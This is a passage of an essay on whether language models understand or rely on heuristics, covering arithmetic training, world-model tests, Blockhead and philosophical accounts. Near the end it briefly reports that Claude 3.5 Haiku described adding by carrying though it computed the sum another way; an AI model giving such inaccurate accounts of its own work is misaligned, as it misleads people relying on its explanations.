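The answer digit is the last digit of *ĉ*ₖ, and the remaining digits are the carry to the next column. The units column needs one product, while the fourth column needs four, plus a carry that depends on six earlier products. A rule that uses only some of these products gives the wrong digit most of the time, so learning part of the method brings little improvement during training.

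Two changes to the training fixed the failure. In one, the researchers started with examples that included the written working, then removed a few tokens of it after each pass through the data until only the question and answer remained. The same two-layer network then reached 100% accuracy. In the other, they never showed the network any working but also trained it to predict *ĉ*ₖ at each digit, and it reached 99% accuracy.

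In the network trained with disappearing steps, attention heads in the first layer each picked out a pair of digits and stored information about their product at an earlier position. Heads in the second layer collected the products needed for the current digit. The ordinary network had no such arrangement. The architecture was therefore capable of the procedure, but ordinary training produced only a partial solution. Bai and colleagues note that their second repair is specific to multiplication, because someone must know which intermediate value to supply.

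They blame the failure on the long distances between digits that have to interact. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) counters that these distances come from writing the numbers in a single line. In a two-dimensional layout, like the one people use on paper, long multiplication needs only local steps, and a model with 321 parameters can do it. On either view, a compact procedure exists, but the usual combination of text and training makes it hard for a model to find.

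### Detours in Manhattan

Similarly, tests of world models check whether a model that predicts well also has the structure, such as a map or physical laws, that it would need when the situation changes. In an early example, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each set of directions listed a start, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "east".

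The researchers trained one model on shortest routes and another on random walks through the city. For new pairs of start and destination, 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible, and a probe could read the current location from its activations 91% of the time. The researchers then forced detours by occasionally replacing a model's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table shows how often the models still reached the destination by a valid route.

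| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 tokens. At that length, a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would affect roughly a third of rides, which is about the share that failed. So a single wrong turn was probably enough to make the first model fail in most cases. Shortest routes never contain wrong turns, so its training data had no examples of recovering from one.

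The random-walk model was much more robust, but its map was also flawed. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same onward routes should be valid after both. The random-walk model scored 0.50 out of 1 on a test of this, and the shortest-route model scored 0.10. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's routes, it included streets pointing in impossible directions and others that would have to pass above nearby streets.

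They also took routes from the real map, added random errors at the same rate as the model's, and reconstructed a map from those. This map was much closer to the real Manhattan than the model's was, so occasional mistakes in following a correct map can't explain the model's map. The addition studies lack a comparison like this.

### Planets without gravity

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns the law of gravity. They trained a model with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different simulated solar system. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions of planets in new systems.

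They then trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on each planet, and had a program search for a formula that matched its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, none of them close to Newton's. One was

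*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁))

which ignores the distance altogether. A simple comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law in all five samples. The researchers conclude that the transformer had learned piecemeal heuristics.

In another small test, three general-purpose models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each received 450 positions from each of five systems, with the force given at ten of those positions, and had to fill in the remaining forces. The prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces. Most of the results were poor. These models had presumably read Newton's law many times, so being able to state a law doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it when the question doesn't name it.

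*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the transformer's failure to its inputs. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The model had to learn which bins were close together, and it never fully did. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token embeddings with an *R*² of only 0.86, and without accurate positions a model can't work out distances or forces.

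Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training, so that the model learned to handle its own small errors. What it learned depended on how many earlier positions it was given. With 100, its activations encoded the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two, the pattern reversed, with an *R*² of about 0.999 for the forces and 0.9 for the ellipse. The model given more positions predicted more accurately.

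This complicates the original conclusion. Fitting an ellipse and following it is a compact, correct procedure for a planet orbiting a single star, and Kepler used it before Newton explained it. A network that learned this procedure would fail a test for Newton's law, but it would not be a bag of heuristics. It would make wrong predictions when a second large body disturbed the orbit, because the ellipse is a principled answer to a narrower problem. However, Liu and colleagues relied on probes, which showed that the quantities were present in the model but not that the model used them. They also simplified the original task.

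### Identical outputs from different networks

Some differences between mechanisms may never appear in a model's answers. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of small networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's answer to every possible input. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people "bred" pictures by repeatedly choosing which ones to vary. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to reproduce the same picture.

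In Kumar and colleagues' main example, both networks draw the same nearly symmetrical skull. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and features such as the mouth are represented once for both sides. The trained network is a patchwork that becomes symmetrical only at the output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can open the mouth or make the skull wink, but in the trained network it just distorts the image. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it splits one concept into separate pieces, and entangled, because the pieces interfere with one another.

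They suspect that large language models have the same problem. In their example, GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers to get 9. But it answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese in all three trials, even though the kind of object shouldn't affect the total. They argue that larger models can hide such fractures by covering more cases, but that the fractures still cause problems when a model has to learn something new or work where data is sparse.

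Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network would look more orderly if they examined combinations of neurons instead of single ones. They used a statistical method to look for better directions, and also changed the weights along random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the Picbreeder network still varied in meaningful ways.

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions to these picture tasks, but only within a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns, so it does not inevitably produce fracture. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares the paired networks and finds that the organised ones are better at keeping old abilities while learning new ones.

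The comparison with language models is still loose. A network that draws one skull can get every pixel right without representing symmetry, while a language model uses the same weights for an enormous range of texts and benefits from sharing them. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons to add plain numbers, months and hours, which is the opposite of a fractured concept. GPT-3's trouble with poultry is fractured behaviour, but a few trials on one old model can't show how common such behaviour is.

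### Working out 347 × 6 on paper

So far, most of these models had to answer without written working. A model that writes out intermediate steps can follow an ordered procedure even if each forward pass relies on heuristics. To multiply 347 by 6, it could proceed as follows:

1. 7 × 6 = 42. Write 2 and carry 4.
2. 4 × 6 = 24, and 24 + 4 = 28. Write 8 and carry 2.
3. 3 × 6 = 18, and 18 + 2 = 20. Write 20.

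The answer is 2,082, and no single step is hard. Heuristics for "about 40" and "ends in 2" are enough to produce 42, and a stored table of single-digit products would also work. The carry is never more than 8, so there are only 900 combinations of two digits and a carry to learn. These cover every step of multiplying a number of any length by a single digit.

The written text keeps the steps in order and stores intermediate results. Once the model has written "carry 4", attention can copy the 4 into the next step, and the model no longer has to fit the whole calculation into a fixed number of layers. Together, the model and its text then have most of the marks of an algorithm, including coverage, compactness and steps that depend on one another.

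Written steps are evidence of a procedure only if the answer depends on them, which one can test by editing them. If someone changes "carry 4" to "carry 5", a model that relies on the written steps should get 29 in the second step and 2,092 as the answer. If it still answers 2,082, it has either corrected the mistake or computed the product some other way.

Some ordered tracking can also happen within a single forward pass. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Belinda Li, Zifan Guo and Jacob Andreas studied models trained to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of swaps. The models learned one of two mechanisms. One combines neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, so eight swaps take three rounds. The other starts with a shortcut based on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Each swap changes an arrangement from even to odd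 or back, so this rules out half of the possible arrangements. A similar process of combination then identifies the right one among those left. Models that used the first mechanism tended to generalise better.

The shortcut is a heuristic in the narrow sense, but here it is one part of a larger procedure. The number of layers still limits how many rounds of combination the model can do in a single pass. If the model instead writes down the new order after each swap, it has to handle only one swap at a time.

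### Long puzzles and long proofs

Errors still accumulate when a model writes out its steps. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time and doesn't check its work completes 100 steps correctly in 90% of attempts, but 1,000 steps in 37%.

This question was part of a dispute in 2025 over models trained to reason at length before answering. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested such models on puzzles that could be made steadily longer. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs take at least 1,023. The models did well on short puzzles and failed completely beyond a certain size. Supplying the solution procedure in the prompt made little difference. Near the point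 of failure, the models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles got longer.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the longest solutions hit limits on how much a model could write. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study also had no solution, yet the models lost marks for failing to solve them. Models could write a short program to print the moves for a tower of 15 discs when Lawsen asked for one.

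The reply shows that the scores understated what the models could do. A correct program is good evidence of a general method, because it works for any number of discs. But the method may well be common in the training data, and writing a program is a different skill from carrying out a thousand moves without a mistake. The drop in reasoning near the point of failure is still a weakness in how those models used their written steps.

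Checking can make long procedures reliable. If a model or another program catches and repairs 99 out of 100 mistakes, the chance of correctly completing the 1,000 steps in the example above rises from 37% to 99%. Running code also helps, because the computer does the arithmetic. Doing so greatly improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's long additions, and the remaining mistakes came from the model not using the tool or miscopying its answer.

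Bolton and colleagues contrast language models' unreliable arithmetic with their successes in research mathematics, including a proof OpenAI published in September 2026 for the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, concerns the equations of fluid flow.

A proof of this kind is an ordered argument in which one false step can ruin the conclusion. Unreliable arithmetic in a single forward pass is therefore a poor guide to how much a system can work out when it writes down its steps. The proof doesn't show how the individual passes work, and they may well rely on heuristics.

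## What does understanding require of an internal mechanism?

If understanding depended only on behaviour, we could decide whether a model understands anything without looking inside it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued against one version of this view, which holds that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types to it. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than others. The view derives from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

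### Blockhead

Blockhead, Block's counterexample, relies on the fact that only a finite number of conversations fit into an hour of typing. Block imagines a large team that lists every such conversation in which one side's remarks are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would reply. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C, and types its fourth sentence. Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would pass any hour-long test.

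Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius until people learn his method. But Block doesn't think the machine's main fault is that it echoes cleverer people, because it would be just as unintelligent if its list of replies had come about by a cosmic accident. All it does is look them up. By the same reasoning, learning from human writing is not in itself a reason to deny that language models understand it. Whether they do depends on how they process what they learned.

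Block argues only that one kind of processing rules out intelligence, not that all intelligent beings must work alike. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved just like us but processed information differently. He suggests that his machine lacks "richness", which may involve applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits he can't say much more about it.

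### Could such a machine exist?

The most common reply is that no such machine could exist. Block himself gives the numbers. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. If only 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, the list has

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

entries, which is more than the number of particles in the universe.

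Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were just the ability to reply sensibly, even an imaginary machine with that ability would be intelligent. He adds that a smaller machine might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread things. It could combine a limited list of conversations with a "bag of tricks" like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by responding to key words such as "father". Block concedes that such tricks only delay the point at which the list becomes too long.

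The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested changing the definition to require that an intelligent system reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. Block thought this gave up the original view because it sets a condition on how the system works inside.

The size of Blockhead's list makes some behaviour better evidence about the mechanism, though it doesn't show that behaviour is all that matters. A model with 8 billion weights could easily store a table of sums for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so correct answers in that range don't rule out a table. But there are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than any current model has weights. A model that adds such numbers reliably must use some kind of procedure, although it could still be a bag of heuristics. Blockhead is therefore a poor description of a whole language model, but it could accurately describe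 how a model handles a small set of familiar questions.

### Four accounts of understanding

Block's "richness" is too vague to test a circuit against, but other philosophers have described understanding in more detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts understanding with knowledge. You can know that it is raining just by looking, without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding is usually harder to acquire, and the things people understand tend to have many connected parts.

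Michael Friedman (1974) and Philip Kitcher (in the 1980s) held that people understand the world by bringing many facts under a few principles. Newton's laws, for example, cover falling apples, tides and the orbits of planets. Kitcher held that the unity comes from reusing the same patterns of argument. Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression* (2019), accepts the central idea but thinks this version overlooks what people can use. For example, logicians can define "and", "or" and "if" in terms of a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". A system built on it is more unified than the usual ones, but most people find it harder to understand.

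Wilkenfeld proposes that one person understands something better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate representation. Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof for an exam. If the student had forgotten one step, even a trivial one, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers the rules and the general strategy, and can rebuild the rest.

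One way to measure compression is the minimum description length:

total length = *L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*)

where *L*(*H*) is the length of a general hypothesis and *L*(*D* | *H*) is the length of whatever one must add to recover the data from it. A plain list of the answers to all 10,000 sums up to 99 takes about 76,000 bits, since each answer is one of 199 numbers. Suppose that a rule of thumb takes 1,000 bits to write down and gets 99% of the sums right. Its 100 exceptions take about 21 bits each, so the total is about 3,100 bits. An exact rule of the same length would need only 1,000. By this measure, a good but imperfect rule is much closer to the exact rule than to the list.

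In 2016, Alison Hills described understanding why something is true as a set of abilities. Someone who understands can follow an explanation, give one in their own words and draw the right conclusion in a similar case. In an example of hers that Wilkenfeld discusses, a student learns from a good book why Napoleon was a great general. A normally reliable teacher then tells her that he wasn't one, and she ignores this. Hills thinks the student still understands why Napoleon was great but no longer knows why, because she now has good reason to doubt that he was.

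Henk de Regt connects scientific understanding to theories that scientists can use. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. For example, a physicist can see that heating a gas in a closed container will raise its pressure. De Regt and Victor Gijsbers also argue that a false theory can provide understanding. On their view, chemists who thought that burning released a substance called phlogiston did understand combustion, although no such substance exists. Wilkenfeld requires accuracy but is willing to drop the requirement if the arguments against it succeed.

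### Applying the accounts to three adders

The table below applies these accounts to a stored table of sums up to 99, the two-rule machine that combines a range with a final digit, and the network that adds modulo 113 by rotation. The philosophers wrote about people, so the verdicts extend their accounts to new cases.

| Account | Stored table | Two-rule machine | Modular-addition network |
|---|---|---|---|
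| Unification (Friedman, Kitcher) | No | Partly | Yes |
| Compression (Wilkenfeld) | No | Partly | Yes, if the account applies to machines |
| Abilities (Hills) | No | Draws some conclusions but can't explain them | Draws some conclusions but can't explain them |
| Intelligible theory (de Regt) | No | Makes rough estimates but has no theory | No |

A stored table isn't enough for understanding in any of these cases, but a system that has one can still understand. Wilkenfeld remembers the multiplication table up to 12 and can also reconstruct it by repeated addition. Lookup-like features in a language model are therefore weak evidence that it doesn't understand addition, because it may also have a more general way of producing the same answers.

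How we should judge the two-rule machine depends on how it finds the range. If it uses one short rule, it is nearly as compact as the school method, but if it needs a separate rule for every few combinations of numbers, it is closer to the table.

The modular-addition network has the best claim to unification and compression, since one short formula covers all 12,769 sums. But Wilkenfeld's account is restricted to people, and it relies on that restriction to exclude some kinds of compression. A computer can shorten a proof by noting where symbols repeat, as a zip program does. Wilkenfeld says this usually isn't understanding, because a person could hardly remember a proof that way. Networks don't share the limits of human memory, so a version of the account for machines needs another way to exclude zip files. It could require the compressed form to give correct answers for cases that were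 not in the original data, which the network does and a zip file doesn't.

The network does worse by Hills's and de Regt's accounts of understanding. It can add pairs it never trained on, but it would need more training to switch from modulus 113 to 97, because its weights fix the angle for each number. A person who understands clock arithmetic could switch from a 12-hour clock to a 24-hour one immediately. The network also cannot explain its answers. Like de Regt's scientists, the two-rule machine makes rough estimates, but the scientists get theirs from a theory.

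Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying, but it had found the answer another way. For Hills, its explanation could still be evidence of understanding. Carrying correctly explains why the sum is 95, and people can give this explanation even if they worked out the sum differently. The evidence would be stronger if the model could also use the explanation to correct its own mistakes or to add in an unfamiliar number system.

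### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz ask which mechanisms in a language model could grasp connections in the way they think understanding requires. They distinguish conceptual understanding, state-of-the-world understanding and principled understanding, and treat each as building on the one before.

Conceptual understanding requires a feature that connects the many ways in which one thing can appear. The main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The feature responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and its strongest responses are only to that bridge. It also affects what the model writes. When the researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it said it was the Golden Gate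 Bridge.

A concept must also be something that one can misapply. Beckmann and Queloz draw on the view that a feature has the function of representing something because, during training, it helped the model predict text about that thing. On that view, it is an error when the Golden Gate Bridge feature makes the model describe itself as a bridge. Williams and colleagues distinguish an internal signal from what it represents. Researchers often use "feature" for both, but finding the signal doesn't settle what it represents. A signal that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge might represent bridges in general or famous landmarks, so it matters that this one responds specifically to that bridge.

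State-of-the-world understanding requires connections between features that match facts about the world. An MLP could store the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco by activating a feature for the city whenever the bridge feature is strongly active. Some facts change, so a model may also have to update these connections as it reads. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of OthelloGPT, which tracks the board from a list of moves. In a version trained on championship games, the predicted move depended on squares across the board, including some that had no effect on whether the move was legal. They take this as a sign that the model treats the position as a connected whole.

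Beckmann and Queloz also consider a sceptical comparison with climate models. Someone with the right tools could find jet streams in a climate model's numbers, but few people would say the model understands them. They reply that the board is easy to read from OthelloGPT's activations, that its layout there resembles the real board's, and that changing it changes the predicted moves. The last point isn't enough to answer the sceptic, because changing the winds in a climate model would also change its forecast. The layout is less certain evidence because, as Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge, an earlier study found a weaker trace of it even in probes trained on random transformations of the moves. Their best argument is probably that the model represents the board in a simple form that its later layers can use directly.

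Principled understanding requires a compact circuit that connects many facts and generates the right answer for a whole class of inputs. An induction head works on any text, but it doesn't qualify because it only copies what followed the same token earlier, which doesn't connect any facts. They argue that the modular-addition circuit does qualify, and that it "functionally satisfies the main conditions for explanatory understanding". It relies on true facts of geometry, unifies all the sums under one principle that takes up less space than the memorised answers, and gives correct answers for new pairs of numbers. They also see a counterpart to justification, because the circuit applies widely and consistently, and because weight decay pushed the network towards a simple solution.

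### The pocket calculator

A pocket calculator seems to meet nearly all of these conditions. Its adding circuit follows a correct principle, covers every sum that fits on the display, including sums nobody has ever entered, and is far more compact than a table of answers. Most people would deny that the calculator understands addition, but it is hard to see why it doesn't if the modular-addition network does.

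Beckmann and Queloz don't address this objection, but their list of conditions suggests the reply that the network discovered its procedure from examples, while engineers designed the calculator's. In a related distinction, Block credits any pun his machine makes to the programmer who thought of it, but says that if engineers built a machine with general methods for solving problems, the intelligence it displayed would be its own. By Block's standard, the calculator's answers are its own too, because nobody stored the answer to each sum.

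Relying on how the network learned raises a further problem. Suppose an engineer worked out the same weights by hand and entered them in a second network. The two networks would give the same output for every pair of numbers, by exactly the same steps. It would be odd if only one of them understood addition. Learning from examples is good evidence that a system can come to understand things, but it seems to matter less once the procedure is in place. Block's remark about the cosmic accident suggests the same, since he judges his machine by what it does and not by where it came from.

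Another reply is to accept that the calculator understands addition a little. This is fairly easy on Wilkenfeld's account, where understanding comes in degrees and how much is enough depends on context. But Wilkenfeld applies the account to people who use calculators, not to calculators. A scientist whose computer has frozen may still understand a theory, because they know what kind of result to expect and how to get an exact one. Someone who only knows which button to press doesn't understand much. Also, if every device with an exact procedure understands a little, a sceptic could agree that language models understand addition without conceding anything of interest.

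A better reply is that the procedure must be connected to other things the system represents. A calculator adds the numbers a person enters, but the person has to notice that a problem calls for addition and know what the result means. The modular-addition network has the same limitation. Its 113 symbols could stand for numbers or positions on a dial, and nothing in its training connects the symbol for 5 with five apples or the fifth month. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, uses the same few neurons to add plain numbers and to work out dates. Claude 3.5 Haiku used a feature for adding 6 and 9 when it predicted the year of a journal volume, although the text didn't mention a sum.

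This requirement fits Beckmann and Queloz's own framework, in which principled understanding builds on concepts and facts. It excludes the calculator, but also their main example, the one-layer network. The network has the kind of circuit that principled understanding needs, but lacks most of what would make that circuit part of an understanding of numbers. Language models have a better claim to meeting the requirement, even though their procedures for addition are less tidy.

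### Learning a rule on the spot

Even a perfect circuit for addition modulo 113 doesn't help a network with a rule it wasn't trained on. Beckmann and Queloz therefore distinguish crystallised understanding, which a model acquires in training and then applies, from fluid understanding, which it would show by finding a new principle while working on a problem. They adapt the terms from psychology, where crystallised intelligence is the use of learned knowledge and skills, and fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The network would show fluid understanding if, given a few sums modulo 97, it worked out the new modulus and used it for the next sum.

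The main evidence they cite comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a series of tests introduced by François Chollet. In a typical task, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be that every blue square falls until it hits a red one. In their paper, revised in February 2026, Beckmann and Queloz write that people find these tasks intuitive and that language models usually find them harder. Critics have concluded that models only combine heuristics or "program templates" from their training. Beckmann and Queloz reply that this would show a lack of fluid understanding, but that a template can still embody crystallised understanding.

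Language models have since become much better at these tests, so the weak results behind this criticism are out of date. If the test problems are really new, good results are evidence that a model can find and use rules it was not given, because a table of stored answers couldn't produce those results.

High scores are weaker evidence about the mechanism. A model's weights don't change during the test, so it can't develop a new circuit as the modular-addition network did in training, but it can write down a possible rule, check it against the examples and revise it.

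If the model finds the correct rule for an unfamiliar problem and then applies it consistently, it has done what Beckmann and Queloz ask of fluid understanding, even if, as a critic could still argue, it found the rule by combining more templates more skilfully than before. Researchers could check that the answer depends on the rule by editing the model's written working, as with the carry in 347 × 6. If they changed "red" to "green", the blue squares should stop in a new place.

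## Can a system understand by means of heuristics?

Someone can add 47 and 38 by rounding them to 50 and 40, adding these to get 90, and subtracting the extra 5. Using this shortcut gives no reason to doubt that they understand addition. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether using heuristics is a reason to doubt that language models understand. Some argue that a system whose success comes from heuristics can't understand anything, while others argue that only the abilities of the whole system matter. Beckmann and Queloz think models have some understanding but don't reliably use it.

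### Success that depends on patterns

The argument against understanding has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system understands a subject only if its success depends on the structure of that subject.
2. A heuristic responds to a pattern that tends to accompany the right answer, and not to the structure that makes the answer right.
3. A system whose success comes from a bag of heuristics therefore doesn't understand the subject, however often it is right.

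In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) compares OthelloGPT's rules to Ptolemy's model, which predicted the positions of the planets fairly well by adding circles to circles. She contrasts this with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system that people can easily use to answer many questions. She thinks a world model must capture causes, be abstract or compressed, and be easy to use. She accepts that OthelloGPT's internal representation of the board is causal, and says that she and some collaborators tried to disprove this and failed. But if that representation comes from many local rules, it is neither abstract nor easy to use, and the rules would not carry over to a ten-by-ten board. She suspects that bags of heuristics also explain why language models fail in sufficiently new situations.

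Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, reaches a similar conclusion from planning problems. He says language models do "approximate retrieval", reconstructing likely text word by word. He counts finding a shortcut as reasoning only if the system can also establish from first principles that the shortcut is correct. His group tested GPT-4 on Blocks World, a puzzle about stacking blocks, and about 30% of its plans were correct. When the researchers renamed the objects and actions, its performance collapsed, while ordinary planning programs had no trouble. Renaming leaves the structure of the puzzle unchanged, so this is good evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar words, though it is weak evidence about the much stronger models that have followed.

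The argument's weak point is its second premise, because some heuristics reflect the structure of a problem. The last digit of a sum follows from the last digits of the two numbers because of how decimal numbers work. The word-overlap shortcut, by contrast, works only on the kinds of sentences that people happened to collect. A bag of heuristics that contains only true rules about digits and sizes succeeds because of the structure of addition, even though each rule captures only a small part of that structure.

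A defender of the argument can reply that knowing many true rules is not the same as knowing what connects them. A model that separately detects each of the 1,036 patterns that make a move legal in Othello may not represent the one rule behind them. This reply supports only a weaker version of the argument, in which the problem is the missing connections rather than the heuristics themselves. However, failure on a ten-by-ten board would not show that the connections are missing. The network that adds modulo 113 by rotation would also need more training to add modulo 97, even though its procedure is about as principled as any that researchers have found.

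The forum post *francois chollet on the limitations of llms in reasoning* quotes a 2024 statement by François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, that language models by themselves could only retrieve memorised templates, not construct new ones. For example, someone who learned at school how to solve *ax* + *b* = *c* only has to fill in the numbers, while someone who knows just addition, subtraction, multiplication and division has to work out a method. Chollet considered retrieving templates a more sophisticated form of memorising answers. His argument would apply even to a perfect circuit for carrying.

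He compared the two abilities to two kinds of student, those who improvise and those who only do their homework. A commenter on the post objected that these students might differ only in degree, and asked why the weaker one couldn't be GPT-4 and the stronger one GPT-6. Results from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have since given this objection considerable support. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports a score of 62.7% when the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the test setup also preserved its earlier reasoning. The model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It wrote down how each game worked as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to plan.

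Chollet had made an exception for models that form part of a search process, and his claim may still hold for a single forward pass. But it is out of date as a claim about what systems built on language models can do. By January 2025, Chollet himself had written that passing even the first ARC test shows more than memorised skill (quoted in Willison, 2025). Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, accepts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra builds symbolic world models. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how it does so, and that the key question is how robust the ability is.

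### Simple parts and capable wholes

A different argument starts from what a system can do:

1. To understand a subject is to have certain abilities, such as explaining it, drawing new conclusions about it and correcting mistakes.
2. A whole system can have an ability that none of its parts has.
3. A system made entirely of heuristics can therefore understand a subject, if the whole system has the right abilities.

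The first premise is close to Hills's account of understanding. The second appears in the best-known reply to the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a man in a room answering questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The man knows no Chinese, and Searle concluded that following such rules isn't enough for understanding. His critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Similarly, a person can understand addition even though no single neuron in their brain does. Dennett gave a more general reason for accepting the second premise. He argued that an explanation of intelligence has to end with parts that are not intelligent, because otherwise the parts would need the same explanation again.

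A September 2025 article in Quanta Magazine compares the search for world models to the parable of the blind men and the elephant. Researchers look for the whole elephant and find a bit of snake, a piece of tree and some rope. If understanding belongs to the whole system, the pieces need to work together as a world model would. OthelloGPT does fairly well by that standard, since its imperfect local rules together produce a representation of the board that it uses correctly.

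Blockhead is a counterexample, since it can explain things, draw conclusions and apologise for its mistakes just by looking up its replies. A defender can answer that the parts of a system must work together to solve problems whose answers nobody stored, which excludes Blockhead. But this condition, like Dennett's limit on searching, concerns how the system works inside, so the defender gives up the idea that behaviour is enough. The defender can still make the more modest claim that some arrangements of heuristics amount to understanding and others don't. To apply that claim to a particular model, researchers would have to find out how the model's heuristics interact.

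### A motley mix

Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models contain a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms:

1. Some circuits in language models make the kinds of connection that understanding requires.
2. The same models also contain memorised text and shallow shortcuts, which work on the same problems at the same time.
3. These mechanisms sometimes activate or inhibit one another, but no central control ensures that the best one determines the answer.
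4. A model can therefore have what it needs to understand a problem and still give an answer that comes mainly from shortcuts.

Beckmann and Queloz attribute the mix to how models develop. A large model has room for an enormous number of mechanisms, and training does little to limit it to one mechanism per task. For example, Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" by combining associations with the name and with the word "sport". Other models recall that the Colosseum is in Italy in much the same way. Beckmann and Queloz compare a model's output to the verdict of a gigantic committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

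A good mechanism can be outweighed when a model adds up the contributions of several mechanisms. Suppose an argument is invalid but has a believable conclusion. A circuit that follows the argument's logic adds 2 points to the answer "invalid", while three associations with the conclusion each add 1 point to "valid". The model then wrongly answers "valid", by 3 points to 2. Something like this seems to happen when plausible content interferes with the circuit for syllogisms.

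The best objection comes from Beckmann and Queloz's own examples. They treat the network that adds modulo 113 as a striking case of principled understanding, but they also say its five frequencies offer a glimpse of the motley mix, because the network does a separate calculation for each frequency and adds up the results. So combining many mechanisms in parallel can't by itself undermine understanding. Claude 3.5 Haiku also used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59, and it needed both to get the answer.

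They can reply that the trouble comes from differences in quality. The final digits of two numbers are relevant to their sum, whereas the plausibility of a conclusion is irrelevant to whether it follows from the premises. This reply seems right, but it makes arithmetic a poor example of shortcuts replacing understanding, because most of the heuristics researchers have found for addition respond to relevant properties of the numbers, even if imprecisely.

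### How people add

People also use a mixture of methods, even for simple sums. In 1987 the psychologist Robert Siegler published a study of children aged about five to seven. According to an earlier theory, children add by counting up from the larger number, so they solve 3 + 6 by counting "7, 8, 9". The time they take should then depend on the smaller number, and Siegler's average times fitted this well. But he also asked the children how they had solved each problem, and they reported counting up only about a third of the time and remembering the answer about as often. Otherwise they said they had counted from one, split the problem into easier ones or guessed. The theory fitted their times best when they said they had counted up, and poorly when they reported other methods.

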